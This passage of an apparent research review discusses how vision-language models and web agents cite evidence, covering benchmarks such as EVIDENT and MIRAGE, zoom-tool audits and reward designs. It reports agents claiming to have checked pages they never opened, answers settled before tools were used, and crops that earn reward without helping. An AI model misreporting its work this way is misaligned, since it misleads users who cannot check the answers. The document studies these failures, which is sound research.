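| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |

Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro but rarely cited the right evidence. GPT-5.4's SAA is almost twice its recall, so much of its credit probably came from the judge's relevance score. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also one of the models tested.

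De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, used masking on a larger scale to link about 296,000 question-answer pairs to parts of a page. They measured how much less likely the correct answer becomes when a mask covers a region Q of the image I:

Δ_Q = log ρ(I without Q) − log ρ(I)

Here ρ is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the answer a high probability. If covering the "Total" line lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.9 to 0.03, Δ_Q is log 30, or about 3.4. Covering the supplier's address should leave Δ_Q near zero. If the total also appears on a payment slip, covering either copy alone barely changes the answer's probability. The method discards examples with low scores or two candidates with similar scores, so most of the remaining questions should have one clear source.

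Even on these questions, models with more than 30 billion parameters rarely scored above 35 percent for locating the evidence, and those with 3 billion or fewer often scored below 10 percent. Fine-tuning on the dataset raised the scores of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by more than 20 points, enough to overtake much larger models that had not been trained on it.

### Why a right answer can point to the wrong place

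*VisProve* (2026), on tracing answers about scientific papers to their sources, describes a model that correctly answers a ranking question from a chart but puts its evidence box over the neighbouring prose. The paper also cautions that valid support can exist outside the regions that annotators marked. An invoice total may also appear in a covering letter, for example, and a model can correctly cite either.

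A model may also produce the answer from prior knowledge or a guess and then pick a region to cite. Or it may read the right line but be unable to give its coordinates. The user sees a right answer with a wrong box in both cases, but only the first is unfaithful.

Ma and colleagues argue that drawing boxes imprecisely is a minor problem. Imprecise edges caused only 1 to 5 percent of the failures on SAA, whereas citations of the wrong page or element caused 35 to 52 percent. But a badly misplaced box can land on another paragraph, and this would presumably count as citing the wrong element.

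Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested this by changing only how models cite. They gave six open models 719 questions from CiteVQA and asked for either coordinates or word-for-word quotes. For the quotes, separate software divided the document into blocks and matched each quote to the most similar block. They define the attribution hallucination rate as

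AH = P(SAA = 0 | Ans ≥ 4)

This is the share of right answers that lack adequate evidence.

| | Coordinates | Quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | At most 8.1% | 25.9–46.9% |
| Right answers without adequate evidence | 82–97% | 39–65% |

The quality of the answers changed little, so much of the apparent failure to find evidence was a failure to write coordinates. This may also explain part of the low scores on DocAttriBench, which requires boxes. But at least 39 percent of the right answers still lacked adequate evidence. The comparison did not include the leading commercial models, which did much better with coordinates.

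Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better evidence, with the reward

r = (a / 5) × (e_rel + e_cov) / 10

where a judge model marks the answer (a), the relevance of the evidence (e_rel) and its coverage (e_cov) from 0 to 5. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, good evidence earns nothing if the answer is worthless. The rate of attribution hallucination fell to 28.4 percent, and SAA rose from 22.4 to 33.8.

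If a model misreads the invoice line "Total: $1,250" and quotes it as "Total: $1,750", the software will probably still match the quote to that line, and recall will count this as a success. Comparing the quote with an OCR transcript character by character would expose the error, unless the OCR system made the same mistake.

Even a perfect citation shows only that the cited region supports the answer; the agent may not have relied on that region to produce it. Masking shows which region the data-labeling model needs, but the tested model may have used a different one.

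### Twelve kinds of error

A claim can be wrong because the model misread the page or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading. Jin and colleagues trained two models, HalluScope-4B and HalluScope-8B, to mark the wrong words in an answer, name the type of error and explain how to correct it. The twelve error types come from an earlier benchmark, MHALO, and the examples in the table apply them to documents.

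| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Object | Reports a signature that isn't there |
| Perception | OCR | Reads $1,250 as $1,750 |
| Perception | Numerical attribute | Counts five rows in a table of six |
| Perception | Colour attribute | Calls a red stamp blue |
| Perception | Shape attribute | Calls a round stamp square |
| Perception | Spatial attribute | Places the signature at the top of the page instead of the bottom |
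| Reasoning | Numerical relation | Says that $1,250 is more than $5,000 |
| Reasoning | Spatial relation | Says that the date is above the signature when it is below |
| Reasoning | Logical error | Concludes that an invoice is paid because it has a due date |
| Reasoning | Calculation error | Adds 800 and 450 to get 1,350 |
| Reasoning | Knowledge error | Treats a sales tax as a discount |
| Reasoning | Query misunderstanding | Gives the due date when asked for the invoice date |

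On 733 test answers, HalluScope-8B scored an F1 of 59.6 for finding errors and naming their type, compared with 53.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. HalluScope-8B scored 81.0 on the OCR questions, but there were only 44 of them. In 87 percent of the OCR training samples, Gemini 3 Pro had inserted the errors into correct answers. If the test has a similar mix, the OCR score mainly measures how well the model finds inserted errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

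The labels are uncertain too. Three people each checked the same 100 test samples and accepted the labels in 80, 80 and 76 percent of them. Any two of them agreed on 66 to 76 percent of the samples, compared with the 66 to 68 percent expected by chance if they had judged independently at those rates, so they often differed on which labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to choosing the error type, for instance whether a wrong number is a misreading or a miscalculation. It is often impossible to tell from the finished answer, because both errors can produce the same number.

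A diagnosis can still help a model correct itself. After four rounds of feedback from HalluScope, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 68.8 to 81.2 percent. But a general warning that the previous answer might be wrong raised it to 76.8 percent, about two thirds of the same gain. On AMBER, a separate test of image descriptions, the general warning raised the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses with a hallucination from 54.2 to 64.4 percent, whereas the full diagnosis lowered it slightly, to 52.9 percent.

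### EVIDENT and its three success rates

A web agent's evidence is spread over many screenshots, and the agent decides which pages to open. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether such agents see the evidence for their answers. It has 220 tasks on live websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. Some require the agent to match everyday words to a site's own labels. Others depend on needs the user only implies, or on visual details such as icons and photographs.

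People wrote a list of evidence checks for each task. In one task, a user wants Nike Dunk trainers on eBay and trusts only listings with the authenticity badge. The checks require that the agent reached relevant listings, that the badge was visible, and that the agent didn't infer the badge from the brand or price. They don't require a particular listing or route. To test whether the requirements depended on who wrote them, two people independently wrote new checks for 50 tasks, and a third judged that the two sets required equivalent evidence in 48.

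For each task t, Nam and colleagues record three yes-or-no values:

- s(t) is 1 if the answer appears to complete the task.
- e(t) is 1 if the trajectory's screenshots show all the required evidence.
- g(t) is 1 if the observed evidence supports every core claim in the answer.

From these they calculate the task success rate (TSR), the evidence success rate (ESR) and the grounded success rate (GSR) over the set of tasks T:

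TSR = (1 / |T|) Σ s(t)

ESR = (1 / |T|) Σ s(t) · e(t)

GSR = (1 / |T|) Σ s(t) · e(t) · g(t)

Each rate adds a condition, so it can never exceed the one before it. The table shows results for six agents, which Nam and colleagues tested with the same browser software and a 50-step limit. The commercial models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may score higher.

| Model behind the agent | English: TSR → ESR → GSR | Korean: TSR → ESR → GSR |
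|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% → 70% → 56% | 81% → 71% → 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% → 57% → 36% | 74% → 42% → 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% → 61% → 51% | 57% → 44% → 27% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57% → 51% → 46% | 16% → 10% → 5% |
| Fara-7B | 57% → 50% → 36% | 8% → 1% → 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54% → 36% → 23% | 24% → 13% → 10% |

Gemini's agent appeared to succeed on 61 of the 70 English tasks (TSR 87.14 percent). It had seen the required evidence in 49 of these (ESR 70.00 percent), and its claims stayed within that evidence in 39 (GSR 55.71 percent). The ranking of the agents also depends on the measure. Claude's agent completed many more English tasks than the small open model MolmoWeb-8B but had fewer grounded successes, 25 compared with 32, possibly because longer answers contain more claims, any one of which can fail.

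### Successes that hide a failure

The three values sort every run into one of four states. The last column gives the results for Gemini's agent on all 220 tasks.

| State | Task appears complete | Required evidence seen | Core claims supported | Gemini's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success | Yes | Yes | Yes | 107 (48.6%) |
| Claim-ungrounded success | Yes | Yes | No | 48 (21.8%) |
| Hallucinated success | Yes | No | Either | 28 (12.7%) |
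| Task failure | No | Either | Either | 37 (16.8%) |

The two middle rows make up the 34.5 percent of runs that look successful but contain a hidden failure. They are about 42 percent of the runs that would count as successes under an ordinary success rate.

A task on the course website Coursera shows how a hallucinated success arises. The user worked in finance, had no technical background and wanted a data analytics certificate that started from the basics. The agent waited on the home page for two steps, then recommended the Google Data Analytics certificate and described its curriculum in detail. A course card on the home page showed the certificate's title, provider and type, but the agent never opened the course page, so it had seen no evidence that the course suited beginners.

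In a claim-ungrounded success, the agent finds the evidence but also makes claims it doesn't support. One agent looked at photographs of a recreation area and reported that they showed a child playing in the sand, a claim that human annotators did not accept. Unsupported claims were Gemini's main problem on the Korean tasks, with 38 cases compared with 16 of missing evidence. On the English tasks, it had 10 cases of unsupported claims and 12 of missing evidence.

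The 34.5 percent comes from tasks that deliberately leave a gap between the request and what is stated on the website, so it is not an estimate for ordinary web use. Nam and colleagues found a much smaller difference between TSR (43.1 percent) and GSR (34.8 percent) on 45 tasks from Online Mind2Web, an existing benchmark whose requests usually name a specific destination or action.

They also told Gemini's agent not to rely on its internal knowledge. The next table converts the published rates into counts.

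| Instruction | True successes | Hidden failures | Task failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 76 | 37 |
| Don't use internal knowledge | 96 | 43 | 81 |
| The same, with worked examples | 82 | 38 | 100 |

Nam and colleagues conclude that prompts alone don't improve grounding, since GSR fell. But the simple instruction also removed 33 hidden failures while losing 11 true successes. That may be a good tradeoff for a user who can't check the answers, because a task failure is often easier to notice. The tradeoff is worse if many of the hidden failures contained correct answers, but these scores don't show how many did.

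### How well the judge reads

All these rates depend on a judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B. It first turns each screenshot into a written record of the text and visual details. Then it links the agent's claims and the evidence checks to entries in that record. Finally, it decides whether those entries are sufficient. The last two steps use only the written record.

The judge and human annotators chose the same one of the four states in 91.27 percent of 126 runs. Agreement was 95 percent for tasks about matching labels and 86 percent for visual tasks. Two other judges, from the GPT and Gemini families, agreed with the annotators on 88 and 92 percent of the runs.

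The written record matters a lot. Nam and colleagues varied only the judge's input, keeping the judge model and the agents' runs the same. The table shows the judge's agreement with people by run length.

| Judge's input | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written record of the evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, with earlier OCR text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
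| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Shrinking the screenshots removes small text, just as it does for an agent. Showing eight at a time preserves more detail, but the judge may then fail to connect a claim to a much earlier screen.

However, the judge is also a VLM and can make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent reads $1,250 as $1,750 and the judge's record also contains $1,750, the judge will confirm the claim. The instructions for making the record add to this risk. Under them, when text looks slightly corrupted but the screenshot strongly suggests a common Korean product term, the judge should write the most visually plausible text and note its uncertainty. It could replace an unusual printed word with a familiar one.

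The record can also omit evidence the agent saw. In one task, an agent recommended a table for its round top and slim legs, both visible in the product photograph. The first stage didn't record those details, and all three judges wrongly rejected the grounded answer. In the recreation area example, all three judges disagreed with the human verdict. The main judge accepted the unsupported claim about the photographs, while the other two decided that the agent had never seen the evidence because their records omitted the photographs.

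Some disagreements are instead about how much evidence is enough. An agent searched the US National Weather Service site and reported no active storm warning for Oklahoma City. The human annotator and the GPT judge accepted the search result as evidence, but the other two judges required the city's alerts page and marked the task as failed. In the Coursera example, a smaller judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, made the opposite mistake by accepting the course title as proof of what the curriculum covered. The check required a description, and the researchers had to correct the model's judgment.

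Three people also reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the main judge had labelled as hallucinated successes, and all three agreed with the label in 25. This is good evidence that the judge is usually right when it applies this label to Gemini's agent. The review doesn't measure how many hallucinated successes the judge missed, because it covered only flagged runs. The overall error rate of about 9 percent also makes small differences between agents unreliable, especially with only 70 English tasks.

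### The objection from background knowledge

Strict scoring can penalise an agent for using background knowledge. A shop assistant can use common sense to recommend a sofa bed for overnight guests, even if the label doesn't say that guests may sleep on it. The judge's instructions for EVIDENT rule out common sense, typical product knowledge and inferred suitability as support for a recommendation. If the judge needs a word such as "likely" or "suggests" to explain why the evidence supports a claim, it must reject the claim.

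Nam and colleagues reply that they measure verification separately from correctness. A correct answer that the agent didn't verify still counts towards TSR and loses credit only in ESR and GSR. They add that their tasks concern details such as prices and availability, which a model can't confirm from memory because they change or are specific to one website. But they concede that the strict rule may give too little credit to answers that combine observed evidence with reasonable inference, and they advise against treating the scores as a complete measure of usefulness.

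The reply is convincing for prices and stock levels but weaker for stable facts, such as what a sofa bed is for. It also ignores how the agent presents a claim. An agent that says "This certificate is generally considered suitable for beginners, but I haven't checked the course page" is being honest about its source. If it says "the course page says it is for beginners" without having opened the page, it is hallucinating. The scoring rules make no separate allowance for claims that the agent openly attributes to background knowledge, so some of the 48 claim-ungrounded successes may be reasonable advice that the agent didn't present as coming from the screen.

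### Claims about pages the agent never opened

An agent that claims to have consulted a record it never opened is much harder to defend. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) looked for such claims using a benchmark called MIRAGE (formerly PATHWAYS), which is unrelated to the *Mirage* study of missing images. The benchmark has 750 tasks in which the first page often suggests the wrong decision and the decisive evidence is elsewhere. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the customer's order history. The experiments used 115 of the tasks and eight models. The agents received the text of web pages rather than screenshots, so misread images can't explain their errors.

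Software extracted numbers, names, web addresses and similar details from each agent's reasoning, then searched for them in the pages the agent had visited and in the known facts of the case. Of 2,424 trajectories, 12.6 percent contained a fabricated detail, such as a citation of a page the agent never opened or a number that appeared on no page it had visited. In the shopping tasks with an ordinary prompt, the rate was 32 percent for GPT-5.1 and 6 percent for Qwen3-235B. With the ordinary prompt, the average across all models and tasks was about 20 percent. The overall rate of 12.6 percent is lower, presumably because it includes trajectories in which the agents received hints about where to look.

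Matching text in this way avoids a judge's misreadings, but it can accept unsupported claims and reject supported ones. If an agent correctly guesses a detail from an order history it never opened, the guess matches the known facts and counts as verified. The software may also label a correct total as fabricated when an agent counts 14 orders on a page that never states the number.

An agent's decisions are poor evidence of whether it investigated. A separate judge model scored the agents' reasoning against the facts of each case, and in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and website, agents scored lower for reasoning than for decisions. One of the widest gaps was on Reddit tasks that involved checking facts against images, which these text-only agents couldn't see. They scored 64.2 percent for their decisions and 1.5 percent for their reasoning. An agent can often choose an acceptable action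 without finding the evidence, because there are only a few possible actions and similar ones earn partial credit.

With hints, agents visited more of the required pages but didn't always make better decisions. On the shopping tasks, the share of required pages visited rose by 16 points and the decision score by 11. On the Wikipedia tasks, the share rose by 3 points, but the average decision score didn't change, and five of the eight models made worse decisions. Sakib and colleagues suggest that these agents struggled to override a plausible first impression even after finding evidence against it.

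## Whether tool outputs contain the evidence and whether the answer uses them

Sakib and colleagues saw that an agent can open the right page and still ignore what is there. Zoom tools make this failure easier to study because each output is a separate image. A tester can check what the image shows, replace it, and see whether the answer changes.

### How crop-and-zoom reasoning works

Suppose an agent has to read the total on a large scanned invoice.

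1. The model receives the question and the page, which the software has probably shrunk.
2. It writes some reasoning, for example that the total is too small to read, and a tool call with the coordinates of a box.
3. A program cuts that region out of the original file, enlarges it if necessary and returns it.
4. The encoder turns the crop into new visual tokens, which join the context after everything the model has already seen and written.
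5. The model continues from this longer context and either zooms again or answers.

Su and colleagues describe such a crop as new visual evidence that enriches the model's understanding. But the whole page and the model's earlier reasoning stay in the context, so the answer can come from any of them. If the agent crops the supplier's address and then reports a total of $1,250, the crop doesn't contain the evidence for that total. If it crops the right line but had already settled on $1,250, the crop contains the evidence but may not have affected the answer. In both cases, the log shows a zoom followed by an answer.

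Most of the research uses photographs rather than documents. V\* has 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large images, and HR-Bench has 800 questions at 4K resolution and 800 at 8K. Four open models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, appear repeatedly. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner call a ready-made crop tool, while Thyme and CodeV write Python code to crop the image.

### CodeV's score for relevant crops

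Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, measured how often a correct answer came with a relevant crop. GPT-4o received the question and one crop at a time, and judged whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. The score is

correct answers with at least one relevant crop / all correct answers

The paper's full results divide by all test questions instead. The table converts them to shares of correct answers.

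| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 8% | 1% | 2% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 43% | 29% | 11% |
| DeepEyes | 59% | 34% | 10% |
| CodeV | 80% | 44% | 19% |

DeepEyes and CodeV both answered 84.8 percent of the V\* questions correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

The score gives no credit to a model that reads the answer from the whole image without zooming, which is too strict because the answer may still be faithful. Thyme called a tool in fewer than 10 percent of its runs, which explains most of its low score. However, Hou and colleagues found that it often wrote as if it had a cropped image when it had made none, which is a hallucination.

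In other respects the score is too lenient. A model passes if any one of its crops shows the target, no matter how many others miss it. If each crop had an independent 40 percent chance of showing the target, a model would pass 40 percent of the time with one crop and 78 percent of the time with three. On an invoice, a crop that showed the word "Total" but cut off the amount might also pass, because the judge looks for anything the question mentions.

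Extra attempts may explain part of CodeV's lead. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people check a sample of the models' first crops on V\*. The target was visible in 67.5 percent of CodeV's first crops and 66.3 percent of DeepEyes's. These figures include runs with wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that CodeV's first crop is hardly more likely to show the target.

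### Rewarding useful crops

Hou and colleagues blame irrelevant crops on the rewards used in reinforcement learning. If a model earns a bonus for a correct answer that follows a tool call, a pointless crop earns as much as a useful one. They trained CodeV with the reward

R = λ_acc r_acc + λ_tool r_tool

where r_acc scores the answer, r_tool is the average score of the tool calls, and the weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc. A judge model scores each call from the question and the tool's output, without seeing the model's reasoning or code. Because r_tool is an average, a bad crop lowers the reward even when another crop is good. The training is therefore stricter than the test. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model drifted towards reasoning in text without tools, and its average score on perception benchmarks was 67.5 instead of 69.7.

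Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, also tell the model whether each crop was useful. A second copy of the same model, which they call a subagent, receives the question and the crop and returns a verdict with a reason. If the verdict is "helpful", the main agent gets both the crop and the verdict. If not, it gets only the verdict, and can crop again or go back to the whole image. The tool part of the reward is

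r_tool = 1 − (n_fail + n_unhelpful) / n_tool

where n_tool is the number of calls, n_fail the number that produced no output and n_unhelpful the number judged unhelpful. If one of three calls fails and another misses the target, r_tool is 1/3.

The model earns this reward even if its final answer is wrong. When the researchers rewarded it only for correct answers, the share of failed tool calls rose to a peak of about 18 percent, and the model eventually stopped using tools. On hard questions, that scheme had neither rewarded good crops nor penalized broken code.

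The next table shows how much each part of the method contributes. It gives the share of correct answers with at least one helpful crop, leaving out runs that produced no crop. Another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the crops.

| Version of FaithEyes | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
| No verdicts shown to the main agent | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% |
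| No scaling of the tool reward | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% |

These figures include the crops that FaithEyes itself rejected. Excluding them raises the share on HR-Bench 8K from 70.8 to 91.2 percent for a version built on Qwen3-VL-8B, partly because a run whose only crop was rejected drops out of the calculation. The lower figure is the better measure of how well the model chooses where to crop.

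The subagent may also have learned from its training data to reject some good crops. The worked examples came from runs with one or two tool calls. In every two-call run, Wang, Xing and colleagues labelled the first crop unhelpful and the second helpful, without checking what the first one showed. They then had a model write reasons to fit the labels, and told it to blame imprecise cropping if the target was visible.

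FaithEyes's verdicts also shifted the model's attention towards the helpful crops. The paper cautions that this doesn't show the answers strongly depend on the crops, since all the images still received much less attention than the text.

### How models respond to right and wrong crops

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models detect whether a crop contains the target. They let each model make its first tool call on V\*, then replaced the returned crop with one centred on the target, a random crop without the target, or a blank image. A judge model then decided whether the next piece of reasoning reported seeing the target. The last column gives accuracy over the correct and random crops combined.

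| Model | Denied seeing a visible target | Claimed to see the target in a random crop | Claimed to see it in a black image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes almost always claimed to see the target and CodeV almost never did, so both were right only about half the time. The paper's introduction also applies the 98.8 percent figure to Pixel-Reasoner, but the table shows it only for DeepEyes. FaithTwI is the researchers' own model.

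CodeV's result shows why a relevant crop isn't enough. Its training rewarded it for cropping the right region, but when it received a correct crop, it usually wrote that the target wasn't there. One possible reason is that some of its worked examples contain two rounds of tool use. FaithEyes excluded the first call of such examples from training so that its model wouldn't learn to make a deliberate mistake and then correct it. CodeV may have learned to dismiss its first crop routinely. This would fit the human review, in which it zoomed again after 76 percent of crops that missed the target but also denied seeing most of the visible targets. This explanation is harder to reconcile with Hou and colleagues' report that CodeV usually makes only one call on V\*.

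DeepEyes often seems to settle on an answer before it receives the crop. In 88 percent of questions, its reasoning before the first tool call already stated or implied an answer, and 95 percent of those answers matched the final one. Asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green, chose the option "green" and then called the zoom tool. This explanation doesn't fit Pixel-Reasoner or CodeV, which gave an early answer in only 22 and 8 percent of questions, respectively.

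Four people labelled 672 of the responses to check the judge. The judge agreed with them 95.6 percent of the time on replaced images, where the tester knows what the crop shows. It was much less reliable at deciding whether a model's own crop showed the target, with a kappa of 0.44 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). CodeV's and FaithEyes's scores depend on this decision. They use other judge models, but the low kappa is a reason to distrust small differences between such scores.

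### Training on questions that need a zoom

Zhao and colleagues suspect that models learn to ignore crops when they can answer the training questions without them. They repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way. Its accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, while the rate at which it claimed to see the target in a crop that lacked it rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. The model was learning to answer from the whole image while still calling the tool.

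They therefore trained FaithTwI on questions that satisfied

accuracy with the image and the correct crop − accuracy with the image alone ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement. They measured both accuracies on the current version of the model, because a question that needs a zoom early in training may not need one later. Only 23 percent of the questions they checked passed. An extra reward encouraged the model to answer without the tool when it could do so reliably. The training also included images with the evidence covered, for which the right response was that the question couldn't be answered.

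FaithTwI answered 90.1 percent of the V\* questions correctly, compared with 78.5 percent for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On HR-Bench 8K, using tools to zoom raised its score from 71.5 to 77.3 percent. For the other three models, tools added at most 3 points and sometimes lowered accuracy.

The choice of questions explains little of FaithTwI's improvement in recognising what a crop shows. Its accuracy on that test was still 91.9 percent with both the question selection and the extra reward removed, but only 51.9 percent without the 1,000 worked examples that preceded reinforcement learning. Those examples taught the model to describe each crop and state whether the target was visible, which is what the test measures. The test covers only the first response after a crop, so a model can describe the crop accurately and still base its final answer on something else.

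### Turning tools off and replacing every crop

Hou and colleagues tested whether crops affect answers on V\* by replacing all tool outputs with random crops. CodeV's reasoning changed in 83 percent of runs and its later tool calls in 45 percent, but its final answer changed in only 9 percent. They report that CodeV often switched to another line of reasoning or answered directly. The final answer changed in 5 percent of runs for DeepEyes and 1 percent for Pixel-Reasoner. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tools. The results support this for its reasoning and later tool calls, but much less for its answers.

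In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (August 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues carried out a fuller audit of six open models on five benchmarks. They first compared each model with and without tools, changing only its instructions and access to the tool. Then they replaced every crop during the run with a random crop of the same shape from the same image. The model could react to the wrong crop, for instance by trying again, up to a limit of 12 calls. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on V\*.

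| Model | With tools | Without tools | All crops replaced | Replaced, with a forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 | – |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 82.0 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 84.2 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

DeepEyes did equally well with the right crops, the wrong crops and no crops. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that its answer is usually settled before it receives a crop. We can infer little from Thyme's small change, because it made only about one tool call per ten questions, so there were almost no tool outputs to replace.

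About 43 of the 61 points that Qwen3-VL-8B lost came from missing answers, so the fall is weaker evidence that the model relies on its crops than its size suggests. The model often tried again when a crop didn't match its request, which raised its average number of calls from 1.1 to 6.5. It reached the limit in 59 percent of runs, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong. When Wang, Peng and colleagues told the model at the limit to answer immediately, its accuracy recovered to 73.0 percent.

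They consider the remaining 18-point drop consistent with the loss of useful evidence, but note that other reactions may contribute. The result without tools suggests that those reactions matter a lot. If the model had only lost the benefit of zooming, it should have scored about 84 percent, but it scored 11 points lower. The wrong crops probably misled or distracted it. For Mini-o3, an open model trained to search images over many steps, the accuracy of the forced answers was 46 points below its accuracy without tools.

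Black images reduced accuracy less than random crops did for the two Qwen3-VL models, but more for Mini-o3, which fell to 13.6 percent. With black images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8 percent even without a forced answer. In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph. A crop from elsewhere in the same photograph looks like a valid result, so the model has more reason to keep searching. A crop of the wrong invoice line would look valid too.

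### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing every crop changes the whole run, so it can't show how much a single crop contributed. For that, Wang, Peng and colleagues replaced one crop and kept everything before it the same. They then measured how strongly the model favoured the correct option. At each point they added the marker that introduces an answer and read the probabilities of the answer options. The confidence gap is

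g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

It ranges from −1 to 1. They measured it before the tool call, after the real crop, and after a random crop from the same image. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) of the call is

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

Suppose a model must decide whether an invoice total is $1,250, $1,750 or $7,250, and the correct answer is $1,250. Before the tool call, the model gives $1,250 a probability of 0.60 and $1,750 a probability of 0.30, a gap of 0.30. The gap rises to 0.85 after the real crop, a gain of 0.55, and to 0.40 after a random crop, a gain of 0.10. The VEG is the difference between the two gains, 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

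The random crop contains no evidence about the total, so its gain of 0.10 must come from something else, such as the act of zooming in. Subtracting this from the real crop's gain isolates the effect of what the real crop shows. In practice, the researchers averaged over three random crops. The next table gives the average results per call on V\*.

| Model | Gain after the real crop | Gain after a random crop | VEG |
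|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the correct answer after zooming, but an irrelevant crop produced 87 percent of that gain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a random crop added almost nothing. Its VEG varied widely between calls. In 64 percent of calls, the gap was already above 0.95, so there was almost no room for improvement and the VEG was near zero. In the rest, the VEG averaged 0.55. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, Qwen3-VL-8B's average VEG was −0.20, so the real crops had moved it away from the correct option.

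The gap before the call cancels out of the formula, leaving VEG = g_real − g_random. A positive VEG therefore doesn't prove that the real crop helped. If the gap is 0.90 before the call, 0.90 after the real crop and 0.50 after a distracting random crop, the VEG is 0.40 even though the real crop added nothing. Testers should also report the gains separately, as the audit does.

VEG also requires a known correct answer and a short list of options. For open questions, Wang, Peng and colleagues replaced the gap with the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer. On VisualProbe, another visual search benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B's median VEG was again higher in correct runs than in incorrect ones, but the values varied so widely that the researchers did not apply their thresholds.

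### Four groups of runs

The audit uses these measurements to sort the runs into four groups:

- **No call:** the model answers without using the tool.
- **Calling without looking:** the gap is above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop has a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning:** at least one crop helps, but the model keeps calling the tool after its gap has passed 0.95, or it reaches the call limit.
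- **Calibrated:** at least one crop helps, and the model stops in time.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

Most of the benefit of tools came from the calibrated runs. Tools raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in those runs by 36 points, which added 7.6 points to its overall score. The other three groups together lowered the overall score by 0.7 points. Wang, Peng and colleagues call this the illusion of visual tool use, because a minority of runs produce an average improvement that makes zooming seem helpful in general. On HR-Bench 4K, only 10 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs were calibrated, and they again produced most of the gain.

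The label "calling without looking" is broader than it sounds, because it can also cover a model that zooms in to confirm a total it has already read correctly from the whole page. The crop can't raise the model's confidence much, but the answer is still faithful to the page. The extra call adds time and expense without making the answer less reliable.

This group can also include runs in which crops misled the model. VEG is positive only when a crop favours the correct answer, so a run in which every crop pushed the model towards a wrong answer has no VEG above 0.01. The audit would classify that run as calling without looking, even though the crops had a strong effect. Such runs exist, because the highest VEG per run averaged −0.43 across Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong runs. The definition also makes it less surprising that the gains are concentrated in the calibrated group, since a run can enter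 that group only if a crop moved the model towards the correct answer. A tester could use the absolute value of VEG to measure dependence on crops regardless of correctness.

### Limits of the audit and the role of rewards

All six models are open, the largest has about 8 billion parameters, and the only tool is cropping. Measuring VEG requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The two simpler tests require only control over what the tool returns, so a developer whose own program runs an agent's zoom requests could apply them to a commercial model by returning a different crop.

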